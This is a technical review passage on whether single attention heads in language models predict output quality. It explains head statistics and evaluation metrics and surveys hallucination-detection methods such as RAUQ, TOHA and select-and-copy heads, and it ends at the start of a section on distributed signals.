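# Do individual attention heads predict the quality of language model outputs?

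## What an attention head computes and how output quality is scored

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing a set of small components called attention heads, which mix information between tokens. For every token, a head divides a fixed total of attention among that token and the ones before it. The shares are called attention weights, and anyone running an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) can read them while the model generates text.

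Language models make mistakes, often in fluent prose, and checking their output by hand is slow and expensive. Researchers have asked whether a simple number computed from the attention weights, perhaps from a single head, tracks output quality and might replace some of that checking. Some report that one well-chosen head is informative, others find the signal spread over many heads, and a third group argues that attention weights are the wrong thing to measure. They disagree partly because some summaries of a head mathematically cannot carry any information about content, and partly because "good" is defined differently, with most studies measuring something narrower than quality.

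### How a head produces its weights and its output

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It has 2,880 entries in both models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A single attention head works with far fewer, often 64 or 128.

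The head multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Each of these is a short vector. To find out how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query of $i$ and the key of $j$ (multiply matching entries, then add up) and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products would slow training. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

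$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, because a model that generates text from left to right must not use tokens it has yet to generate. This restriction is called causal masking. The weights from each token are positive and sum to 1.

A toy head shows the steps. Take the four-token text "Paris is in France", and let queries and keys be single numbers, so that $\sqrt{d_k} = 1$. Suppose the keys are 1.39 for "Paris", 0 for "is", 1.10 for "in" and 0.69 for "France", and every query is 1. (In a real head the queries differ too.) The scores for "France" are then just the four keys, and their exponentials are 4, 1, 3 and 2. These add up to 10, so the weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Doing the same for the other tokens, with later positions masked, gives the whole attention matrix:

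| From ↓ to → | Paris | is | in | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | | | |
| is | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| in | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | |
| France | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The weights settle only where information comes from. What moves is the value vectors. If these are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "is", (0, 1) for "in" and (1, 1) for "France", then the head's mixture at "France" is

$$0.4\,(2,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.3\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(1,1) = (1.0,\ 0.6)$$

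A final learned matrix maps this short vector to the full width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the representation of "France". All the heads in a layer do this in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Elhage and colleagues stress that which source tokens a head attends to is separable from what it reads from them and writes to the residual stream. A large attention weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output, which is one reason for the objection that attention weights are the wrong quantity to measure.

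The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 2,304 in all. Llama 2 7B, an older and much smaller open-weight model from Meta that appears in several studies, has 1,024.

### Why the plain average is empty

The most obvious way to summarise a head is to average all its weights. This turns out to be useless, for a reason that has nothing to do with language. In a text of $T$ tokens the matrix has $T$ rows, each summing to 1, so all the weights together sum to $T$. Row $i$ has $i$ entries, which makes $T(T+1)/2$ entries in total. The mean is therefore

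$$\frac{T}{T(T+1)/2} = \frac{2}{T+1}$$

For the matrix above, the formula gives 4 divided by 10, or 0.4. For 100 tokens it gives about 0.02. The formula doesn't use the queries, the keys or the content of the text, so the result is the same for every head in the model and for every text of the same length, whether the text is true or false.

Variants of the average fail in the same way, because they also depend only on the number of tokens. If the software counts masked positions as zeros, the mean over a $T$-token sequence is $1/T$. If the average covers only the rows of an $N$-token answer that follows an $M$-token prompt, the mean is $2/(2M+N+1)$. In older translation models, some heads attend from each output token to a source sentence of $J$ tokens, and their mean is $1/J$.

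Any correlation between this average and quality must therefore come from length, and such correlations can easily occur. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, and the prompts are of similar length, the average weight will be lower for wrong answers. The correlation would be real, but token counts would predict quality just as well without access to the attention weights.

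Some recent models are an exception. In gpt-oss each head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, which, as OpenAI puts it, lets the head "pay no attention to any tokens". *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) gives the form: an extra term $e^s$, where $s$ is a learned number, joins the sum at the bottom of the fraction. If $e^s$ were 10 in the toy head, every weight from "France" would halve and the row would sum to 0.5. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the model MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same device. In these models the average does vary with content, since it reflects how much attention a head withholds. (Half of gpt-oss's layers also limit each token to a window of 128 tokens. That changes the formula for the mean, but on its own it still leaves the mean a function of length.)

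### Statistics that can vary

A useful statistic for an attention head has to depend on where the head puts its attention weight or how unevenly it spreads that weight. Four such statistics recur in the research.

**Previous-token weight** is the weight a head gives to the immediately preceding token. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, average it over an answer of $N$ tokens:

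$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=2}^{N} a_{i,i-1}$$

The sum starts at the second answer token, so it leaves out the weight from the first answer token to the last prompt token. Suppose "Paris" is the prompt in the toy example and "is in France" is the answer. The sum then includes the weights 0.125 (from "in" to "is") and 0.3 (from "France" to "in"), and the previous-token weight is their average, about 0.21.

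**Context share** measures how much a head draws on the prompt as opposed to the text already generated. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, call it the lookback ratio. Their formula does not compare total attention, as the name might suggest. It compares the average weight per prompt token with the average weight per generated token:

$$\text{context share} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

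$A_{\text{prompt}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the average attention weights on the prompt tokens and the answer tokens. From "France", the single prompt token gets 0.4 and the three answer tokens get 0.2 on average, so the context share is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, although only 40% of the attention goes to the prompt. Because the score uses averages, a head that spreads its attention evenly always scores 0.5, whatever the lengths of the prompt and answer. The fraction of its total attention that goes to the prompt would instead fall as the answer grew.

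**Attention entropy** measures how widely a head spreads its weights, wherever they fall. The standard version is Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and reaches its maximum, $\ln T$, when all $T$ available tokens get equal attention. For "France" it is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four tokens, so this head's attention is rather diffuse. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied this measure to the attention between a translation and its source sentence, averaged over the words of the translation.

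A variant, the 2-Rényi entropy, squares the weights first, which gives the largest ones more influence:

$$H_2 = -\ln \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use $H_2$ in the form $1 - \exp(-H_2)$, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. For "France" the squares add up to 0.30, so the result is 0.70. They chose this form because it also equals the sum of the diagonal entries in the matrix of softmax derivatives, which records how far each weight moves when each score changes. Those entries are $a_{ij} - a_{ij}^2$, and the weights sum to 1, so the diagonal adds up to exactly $1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2$. A head with spread-out attention therefore also has a pattern that shifts easily when its scores change.

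**Divergence from uniform attention** asks how far a head is from spreading its weight evenly. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which here reduces to

$$D = \ln T - H$$

For "France", this is 0.11. At a fixed number of tokens, it falls as Shannon entropy rises. This relationship can fail across texts of different lengths, because the maximum entropy grows with length.

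The table below compares the toy head with three extreme heads on the same text. Context share and entropy are the values at "France".

| Head | Plain mean | Previous-token weight | Context share | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy head | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| All weight on the previous token | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weight on the first token | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 1.39 |

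The mean is the same for all four heads. Entropy is also the same for the second and third, even though the second copies from the neighbouring token and the third draws only on the start of the text. So if a study finds that one statistic doesn't predict output quality, another statistic from the same head still might. Many real heads resemble the third and put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

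### What counts as a good output

To test whether any of these numbers tracks quality, researchers need a quality label for each output. The simplest label is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it matches a reference answer. Ostmeier and colleagues use it for trivia, for questions that combine several documents and for mathematics. Van Dijk matches strings for most tasks and compares the final number for school mathematics problems. Exact match is easy to compute and reproducible, but it only works when the right answer is short, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if the wording is unexpected.

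Researchers often use another model to score longer text. AlignScore estimates how well a text agrees with a source. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the text into sentences. A trained language model rates how well each chunk supports each sentence, and AlignScore averages the best rating for each sentence. Vazhentsev and colleagues use it to compare the model's answer with a reference answer for most question answering, and to compare the summary with the original document for summarization.

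*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) does a similar job for translation. It is a model trained to predict human judgements from the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation. Another version works without the reference (*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, 2024). Both versions learn to approximate human judgements, so a head statistic that correlates with COMET correlates with predicted judgements.

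Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark the passages in each response that the source did not support. On 70 summaries they also checked by hand, 97% of GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human judgement. By this measure, only about half of the summaries from Llama 2 7B had no unsupported passages.

Direct human ratings are rarer. Fomicheva and colleagues collected them for about 10,000 sentences in each of six language pairs. Three professional translators scored each translation from 0 to 100. A score of 30 to 50 meant major mistakes, 51 to 69 meant an understandable translation with typos or grammatical errors, and 90 or more meant a perfect translation. If the three scores spanned more than 30 points, another rater's score replaced the most divergent one, and this continued until the scores converged. The researchers then rescaled each rater's scores by that rater's mean and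 spread, to correct for strict and lenient raters, before averaging them.

These human ratings come closest to quality in the everyday sense because they cover both meaning and grammar. Most of the other labels cover only factual correctness or faithfulness to a source, so a study that reports that a head predicts "quality" has usually shown that it predicts one of those two. A summary that copies one trivial sentence from an article is perfectly faithful but could still be bad. Chuang and colleagues tested their method on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. They did not expect a method aimed at unsupported claims to raise that grade, so they added a separate test of faithfulness alone. Ostmeier and colleagues left out summarisation and dialogue because such tasks have no simple right-or-wrong label.

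### How to score the prediction

The studies then measure how well each output's head statistic agrees with its quality label. They use three different scores, which are easy to confuse.

Pearson correlation, written $r$, suits labels on a continuous scale. For statistic values $x_n$ and quality values $y_n$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (x_n - \bar{x})(y_n - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (x_n - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (y_n - \bar{y})^2}}$$

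Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. It also depends on how much quality varies in the data. The English–German translations that Fomicheva and colleagues studied were rated about 85 out of 100 on average, and nearly all were good. Every method they tried correlated poorly with the ratings of these translations, which they attributed mainly to the lack of variation.

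AUROC suits labels with two values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the equivalent definition that gives AUROC its name, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the cut-off score varies.

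AUROC requires yes-or-no labels, so continuous quality scores must first be converted using a threshold. Vazhentsev and colleagues count an output as good if it scores above 0.5 on AlignScore or above 0.85 on COMET, depending on which measure is used. They set these thresholds empirically. A different threshold would relabel some outputs and could change the result.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, avoids the threshold. It imagines a user who throws away the most doubtful outputs and asks how much better the rest become. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs* (2026), which evaluates systems that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, writes out the steps. Sort the outputs by uncertainty, remove a growing fraction of the most uncertain ones, and plot the average quality of what remains. The area under this curve, $A$, is then compared with two benchmarks, random removal and an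 ideal order that removes the worst outputs first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

In an example with four answers, two are right (quality 1) and two are wrong (quality 0), and up to half are removed, most uncertain first. If a head statistic ranks a wrong answer as the most uncertain and a right one next, average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after the first removal and falls back to 0.5 after the second. The ideal order would give 0.5, 0.67 and 1, and random removal stays at 0.5 on average. Summed over these three points, the statistic gains 0.17 over random and the ideal order gains 0.67. The PRR is the ratio of these gains, 0.25.

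A PRR of 0 is no better than chance, like an AUROC of 0.5. A negative PRR is worse than chance, because the statistic rejects the better outputs first. Vazhentsev and colleagues use only the first half of the curve, on the grounds that few users would discard more than half of a model's output. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) keeps rejected outputs in the average but treats them as corrected by a perfect expert. The same ranking can therefore get a different PRR under each convention.

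## The case that one well-chosen head tracks quality

Attention heads do many different jobs, and only some of those jobs have much to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one of the 32 heads in a layer gives some token 0.2 less attention when the model is wrong, while the other 31 behave the same either way. The layer's average attention to that token then falls by 0.2/32, or about 0.006, and ordinary variation between texts would easily hide a change that small. On this view, researchers who average over heads and find little have averaged the signal away and should look for the right head instead.

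A single head can help predict output quality only if informative heads exist and researchers can find them. The earliest evidence comes from machine translation.

### The best head in six translation systems

Fomicheva and colleagues studied the heads that link a model's translation to the source sentence. Attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, should be lower when the model translates well, because each translated word should then draw on only one or a few source words. The team computed this entropy for every such head in every layer and correlated it with human ratings of 1,000 test sentences per language pair.

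The table gives their correlations. The signs for entropy are flipped, so a positive number means that focused attention goes with a better translation. Sequence probability is the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own translation.

| Language pair | Average over heads | Lowest-entropy head | Best head | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.382 | 0.524 | 0.636 | 0.647 |
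| Estonian–English | 0.377 | 0.329 | 0.416 | 0.486 |
| Nepali–English | 0.205 | 0.265 | 0.381 | 0.482 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.399 |
| English–German | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.241 | 0.208 |
| English–Chinese | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.168 | 0.257 |

For all six language pairs, the best head's entropy correlates more strongly with human ratings than the average over heads does, as the dilution argument predicts. For Romanian–English, the best head accounts for about 40% of the variation in ratings, measured by squared correlation, against 15% for the average. For English–Chinese, even the best head accounts for only 3%.

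Sequence probability still does better than the best head for five of the six language pairs, though only slightly for Romanian–English. The exception is English–German, where the best head has a correlation of 0.241 and sequence probability 0.208. That difference is small, given that each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03 with 1,000 sentences. Another probability-based measure, the spread of token log-probabilities within a sentence, reached 0.264 on the same translations.

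Finding the head is the harder part. Fomicheva and colleagues tried taking the lowest entropy among all heads for each translation, which requires no human ratings. This worked well for Romanian–English but did worse than the plain average for four of the other pairs. They needed human ratings to identify the best head, and they note that this makes the method not fully unsupervised. Picking the highest of many correlations also inflates the result. They suggest that attention is a limited guide here because words in two languages don't map onto each other one to one, so a head can spread its attention widely over the source while the model translates it well.

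### The falcon example

Most current language models have no separate source sentence to align with, so Vazhentsev and colleagues looked for a different pattern. They asked Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model with 1,024 heads, what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. The question comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. For each generated token, they plotted how much attention every head in layer 29 gave to the preceding token. Most heads gave it little throughout, but head 25 gave it a lot except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply.

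They found similar drops in other outputs. One came when the same model said fortune cookies originated in Japan, and another when Google's Gemma-2 9B named Mozart as the composer of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". A third came in a one-sentence news summary, at a 10-month prison term that was not in the article.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared whole answers, since hand-picked examples can illustrate almost any pattern. They ranked the model's TruthfulQA answers by AlignScore, took the 10 best and the 10 worst, and averaged the previous-token attention weight over each answer for every head in layers 23 and 29. Certain heads had consistently higher averages on the good answers. Comparing only the extremes exaggerates such a difference, but the same pattern appeared when they compared all answers scoring above 0.9 with all those below 0.1. The good and bad answers were clearly separated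 in the head with the highest average weight, but most of the gap disappeared when they averaged over all heads.

The gap was smaller for the token two places back and almost zero for tokens three to six places back, so they built their method on the preceding token alone.

The proposed explanation is that attention to the latest token reflects local continuity, meaning how naturally the next word follows from the last. On this account, when the model lacks the relevant fact, it relies on general expectations about what usually comes next, and attention moves away from the immediate context. This is plausible, but the comparisons only show that the weights and the AlignScores are correlated.

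### Which token counts as "preceding"

"Attention to the preceding token" could refer to either of two entries in an ordinary attention matrix. One is $a_{i,i-1}$, the weight from token $i$ to the token before it once token $i$ is part of the text. This entry sits just below the main diagonal. The other is the weight from token $i-1$ to itself while the model is choosing token $i$, which sits on the diagonal. The model uses the query at position $i-1$ for that choice because token $i$ doesn't exist yet.

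In the implementation in LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, what the method calls previous-token weight is a token's attention to itself. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq* takes the entries just below the diagonal of a stored matrix. In an ordinary attention matrix, those entries would be each token's attention to the token before it. But LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs* fills row $j$ of the stored matrix with the weights from the query at position $j-1$. This moves each token's attention to itself from the diagonal to the entry just below it.

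The paper's wording fits this, since Vazhentsev and colleagues define the weight as attention to token $i-1$ "during the generation of the i-th token". They also relate previous-token weights to the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, which are its diagonal entries because the matrix is triangular.

In the toy text "Paris is in France", the previous-token weight is 0.21 under the neighbour reading. The code instead averages the attention "is" gives itself (0.2) and the attention "in" gives itself (0.375), which comes to 0.29.

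If the plot in the falcon example follows the same convention, the low weight belongs to the token before "falcon", and the model computed it before choosing "falcon". The weight would have been the same had the model chosen "dagger", so it describes the model's state before the choice and can't be a reaction to the wrong word. This doesn't make the weight less useful as a warning signal, and the warning may even be available one step early. But the convention would weaken the proposed explanation, because attention that leaves the diagonal may simply go to the neighbouring token, which is still immediate context.

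### From one head per layer to a score

Vazhentsev and colleagues turned the pattern into a method called RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification). For each answer, RAUQ selects the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the previous token, without using any quality labels. The idea is that a head's weight has the most room to drop if it is normally high, and carries no information if it is always near zero. In most layers, RAUQ usually selects the same head from one answer to the next.

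The method then combines the weight with token probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $a_i$ the selected head's previous-token weight when the model generates that token. The confidence $c_i$ in each token is

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula carries earlier confidence forward because a model may assign high probability to the words that follow from a doubtful choice. After "falcon", for instance, it could complete the sentence with high probability at every step. Those probabilities would not reflect the earlier doubt, but $c_{i-1}$ would preserve some of it.

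Take a three-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and both previous-token weights at 0.8, the confidences are 0.9, 0.76 and 0.66. If the last weight drops to 0.1, the last confidence becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.76 \approx 0.24$$

RAUQ's uncertainty score for the whole answer is the negative average of the logarithms of the confidences. The drop raises it from 0.26 to 0.60, although the token probabilities haven't changed.

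The last step takes the highest uncertainty across the middle third of the layers. For Llama-3.1 8B these are layers 10 to 22, so the final score uses 13 heads, one per layer. The layers where Vazhentsev and colleagues displayed the pattern for this model (23, 29 and 30) are all outside that range.

After trying values on a small separate sample, they set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, they set it to 0.9, which gives the attention term a weight of only 0.1, and replace token probability with a measure based on how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

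### What the head adds

RAUQ works fairly well, but it also uses token probability, so its results are weak evidence about the head unless the two contributions are separated. Several tests on Llama-3.1 8B help separate them. The tests cover twelve datasets of question answering, summarisation and translation, where quality mostly means factual correctness or faithfulness to the source.

| Score | Mean PRR |
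|---|---|
| Attention only, averaged over heads | 0.101 |
| Attention only, selected head | 0.144 |
| Token probability with recurrence, no attention | 0.330 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.370 |
| Token probability and selected head, no recurrence | 0.388 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

The attention-only rows use a modified version of Attention Score, a 2024 method that sums the logarithms of the self-weights. Vazhentsev and colleagues restricted it to the generated tokens, then added their rule for selecting heads. Selecting heads raised the mean PRR from 0.101 to 0.144, which supports the dilution argument, but the selected head still scores far below token probability.

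The gain was also uneven, with nearly three quarters of it coming from two datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where the model generates at most three tokens, PRR rose from 0.232 to 0.414. On MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, it rose from −0.305 to −0.113, so the head still ranked answers worse than chance. The selected head's PRR was also negative on SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries (−0.043), and on TruthfulQA (−0.025), the dataset on which Vazhentsev and colleagues first described the pattern.

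However, the test may understate how well the head predicts quality. They describe Attention Score as normalised for length, but LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score* adds up the logarithms without dividing by the number of tokens. Each logarithm is negative or zero, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain regardless of their content. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced RAUQ's average with a sum, its mean PRR fell from 0.413 to 0.198, and its PRR on SamSum fell from 0.464 to −0.045. If the attention-only test used the same kind of sum, its result of 0.144 is too low.

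Removing the attention weight from RAUQ's recurrence lowers the mean PRR from 0.413 to 0.330, but this drop overstates the head's contribution. Without attention, the formula is a running average of token probabilities, which performs worse than the ordinary average log-probability (0.370). The increase from 0.370 to 0.413 is a fairer measure of what attention and recurrence add together. About half of that improvement comes from SciQ, a dataset of science questions, where PRR rises from 0.244 to 0.506. On TruthfulQA, RAUQ is slightly worse than average log-probability (0.364 against 0.377).

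The best evidence for a single head comes from a test of which layers to use. With only layer 22, and so only one head for each answer, the score averaged 0.385 on six datasets. The standard version with 13 layers averaged 0.380 on the same datasets, and average log-probability alone averaged 0.315. One head combined with token probability can therefore do as well as thirteen. But the choice of layer matters. Layer 30 alone averaged 0.320, hardly better than using no head, and identifying layer 22 as the right choice requires labelled data.

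Labels seem to matter much less for choosing the head within a layer. When Vazhentsev and colleagues used 100 validation examples per task to pick the best fixed head in each layer, the mean PRR was 0.394, compared with 0.395 for the automatic rule in the same experiment. This result is an advance on the translation work, where the unsupervised rule often failed.

Two other variations measure how far the weight drops from the head's usual level. Both did worse on average, although the falcon example suggests that the drop is the informative event. Subtracting the head's average over the previous five tokens lowered the mean PRR to 0.366, and dividing by its running average lowered it to 0.289. Subtraction helped slightly on TruthfulQA, but on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail it lowered PRR from 0.452 to 0.096. For most purposes, the level of the weight seems to matter more than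 the drop.

In the other variation, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced attention weights with Layer Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a layer contributes to the output, and split the result into as many parts as there are heads. Mean PRR on seven datasets barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.440. They present this as encouraging for models without standard attention. It also suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on anything unique to attention weights.

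RAUQ can assign low uncertainty to wrong answers. Of the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest RAUQ uncertainty, 95% were wrong, but so were half of the 20 with the lowest, mostly because the model had repeated a common misconception. A model that has learned a falsehood well may generate it without low token probability or a drop in attention.

### How firmly the answer is tied to the prompt

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model is supposed to take its facts from documents in the prompt. A head that looks up information in the prompt might then give a more direct signal than a token's attention to itself. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOHA, a topology-based hallucination detector that measures how strongly a head connects the answer to the prompt.

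TOHA treats each head's attention matrix as a graph. Every token is a point, and the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, so strong attention means a short distance. The method sets all distances within the prompt to zero and finds the minimum spanning forest, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that attaches every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. The score is that total length divided by the number of answer tokens, and a higher score means the answer is more loosely connected to the prompt.

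In the toy text, with "Paris" as the prompt, the distances to "Paris" are 0.2 for "is", 0.5 for "in" and 0.6 for "France". The links between answer tokens are all at least 0.7 long, so the shortest forest attaches each token directly to "Paris". Its total length is 1.3, and the score is 1.3/3, or 0.43. If the attention weight from "France" to "in" had been 0.5 instead of 0.3, the shortest forest would have attached "France" to "in" instead of directly to "Paris".

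The score depends on leaving out the connections within the prompt. When Bazarova and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree over all tokens instead, AUROC on one question-answering dataset fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 in one model and 0.60 in another. On a second dataset it fell below 0.4 in both models, so the score tended to rank hallucinated answers as more trustworthy.

TOHA chooses heads using a small set of labelled answers, normally 100. For each head, it subtracts the average score of the grounded answers (those the source supports) from the average score of the hallucinated ones, then ranks the heads by this difference. It tries the top head, the average of the top two, and so on up to ten, and keeps the number that gives the highest AUROC on the labelled set. In the paper's tests, performance was already stable with 50 labelled answers.

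Bazarova and colleagues tested five open-weight models on CoQA and SQuAD, which contain mostly short answers to questions about a passage; MS MARCO, which contains longer answers; and XSum and CNN/DM, which contain news summaries.

| AUROC of TOHA | CoQA | SQuAD | MS MARCO | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
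| Llama 2 13B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.87 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | – | 0.69 | – |

TOHA had the best average rank among nine methods, including several that generate extra answers and compare them. Its results are good for short answers and modest for long ones. On CNN/DM, it does only slightly better than guessing for two of the three models. Bazarova and colleagues attribute the decline to hallucinated tokens being a very small part of a long response, which dilutes their effect on the score. Choosing a good head doesn't prevent this, because the score still averages over all the tokens of the answer.

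These results generally use several heads. But Bazarova and colleagues also tested the method using only the top head in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and report that detection remained strong, though they show this in a graph without stating the scores. Four heads in Mistral 7B and three in Llama 2 7B separated hallucinated from grounded answers on all the datasets they compared.

They also suggest what these heads do. Many are among the 25 heads in the model that copy most strongly, meaning that they find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. When there is nothing to copy, such a head tends to attend to the first token. This is often the case when a model makes things up instead of answering from the documents, and Bazarova and colleagues saw that the chosen heads often gave the first token a lot of weight in hallucinated answers.

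This suggests a way to find heads without any labels. Bazarova and colleagues averaged the scores of the four strongest copying heads, with no selection step. In Llama 2 7B the AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO. In Mistral 7B it dropped from 0.89 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.76 to 0.66 on MS MARCO. Copying therefore explains a good part of the signal in these heads, but in Mistral the heads selected with labels were better predictors.

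The choice of statistic matters as well as the choice of head. Bazarova and colleagues ran the same selection procedure with context share in place of the graph score. In Llama 2 7B, context share had an AUROC of 0.76 on CoQA and 0.59 on XSum, compared with 0.90 and 0.68 for TOHA. In Qwen2.5 7B, it had 0.71 and 0.58, compared with 0.79 and 0.69. A simple average from a well-chosen head therefore carries information about faithfulness, but a good deal less than a statistic designed for the purpose.

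TOHA and RAUQ also differ in which attention patterns count as signs of a good answer. RAUQ uses only the diagonal of the attention matrix, and TOHA uses only the entries off it, since a link in its graph always joins two different tokens. The weights from each token sum to 1, so a larger diagonal entry leaves less weight for the others. If every token's weight on itself is 0.9, no other weight can exceed 0.1, and every distance in TOHA's graph is at least 0.9. Such a head would indicate confidence under RAUQ, but a weak connection between the answer and the prompt under TOHA. Both methods can still work, because they choose different heads for different jobs. But no single property makes a head informative, and a head that is useful with one statistic may be useless or misleading with another.

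### Heads that choose between given answers

Multiple-choice tests offer a different kind of evidence, because an answer can be read from a single head. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call select-and-copy heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the option that best fits the question and copy information from it.

They read an answer from a head by comparing how strongly it attends to each option. The query comes from the last token of the prompt, and the line break at the end of each option represents that option, since the model has read all of it by then. The simpler of their two scores takes the attention weight from the last token to each line break and picks the option with the highest weight. The other, the QK-score, takes the dot product of the query and key without the model's usual adjustment for position,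 so that an option's place in the list doesn't affect its score.

Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the head whose QK-scores picked the right answer most often on 5% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The four main datasets cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue. For Llama 2 7B with no worked examples in the prompt, using a single head's QK-score improved accuracy by 7–16% over the model's own answers. For larger models, the improvement was up to 10%. With worked examples, the single-head method matched or beat the other methods, with the clearest gains on the dialogue dataset.

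A head can thus favor the correct answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. Tulchinskii and colleagues found the best heads in the middle layers, and suggest that later layers revise the information and make the answer worse. If so, disagreement between a good head and the output could be a useful sign that the output is wrong.

However, part of the gain arises because small models often struggle with the format of multiple-choice tests. Some favour a particular letter whatever the question. Tulchinskii and colleagues isolated this problem with a test in which the model only had to find the option containing a given word. Reading the answer from a head raised accuracy by almost 60%, to nearly perfect. The model had located the right option but failed to output its letter, a step that a head score avoids. This kind of error doesn't arise when a model writes freely.

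The method also needs a list of candidate answers to compare, which ordinary generated text doesn't provide. The main results rely on the QK-score, and the option with the highest QK-score may not have the highest attention weight. The results therefore support the claim that individual heads contain information about correctness more strongly than the claim that attention weights are the best way to read it.

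## The case that the signal is spread over many heads

Many heads may each carry a weak signal about whether an answer is right, and these signals may overlap. A combination of heads would then predict correctness well even if no single head did, and losing any one of them would hardly affect the prediction. Averaging the heads would strengthen a signal they share, because their random variation partly cancels, but would dilute a signal that only one head carries.

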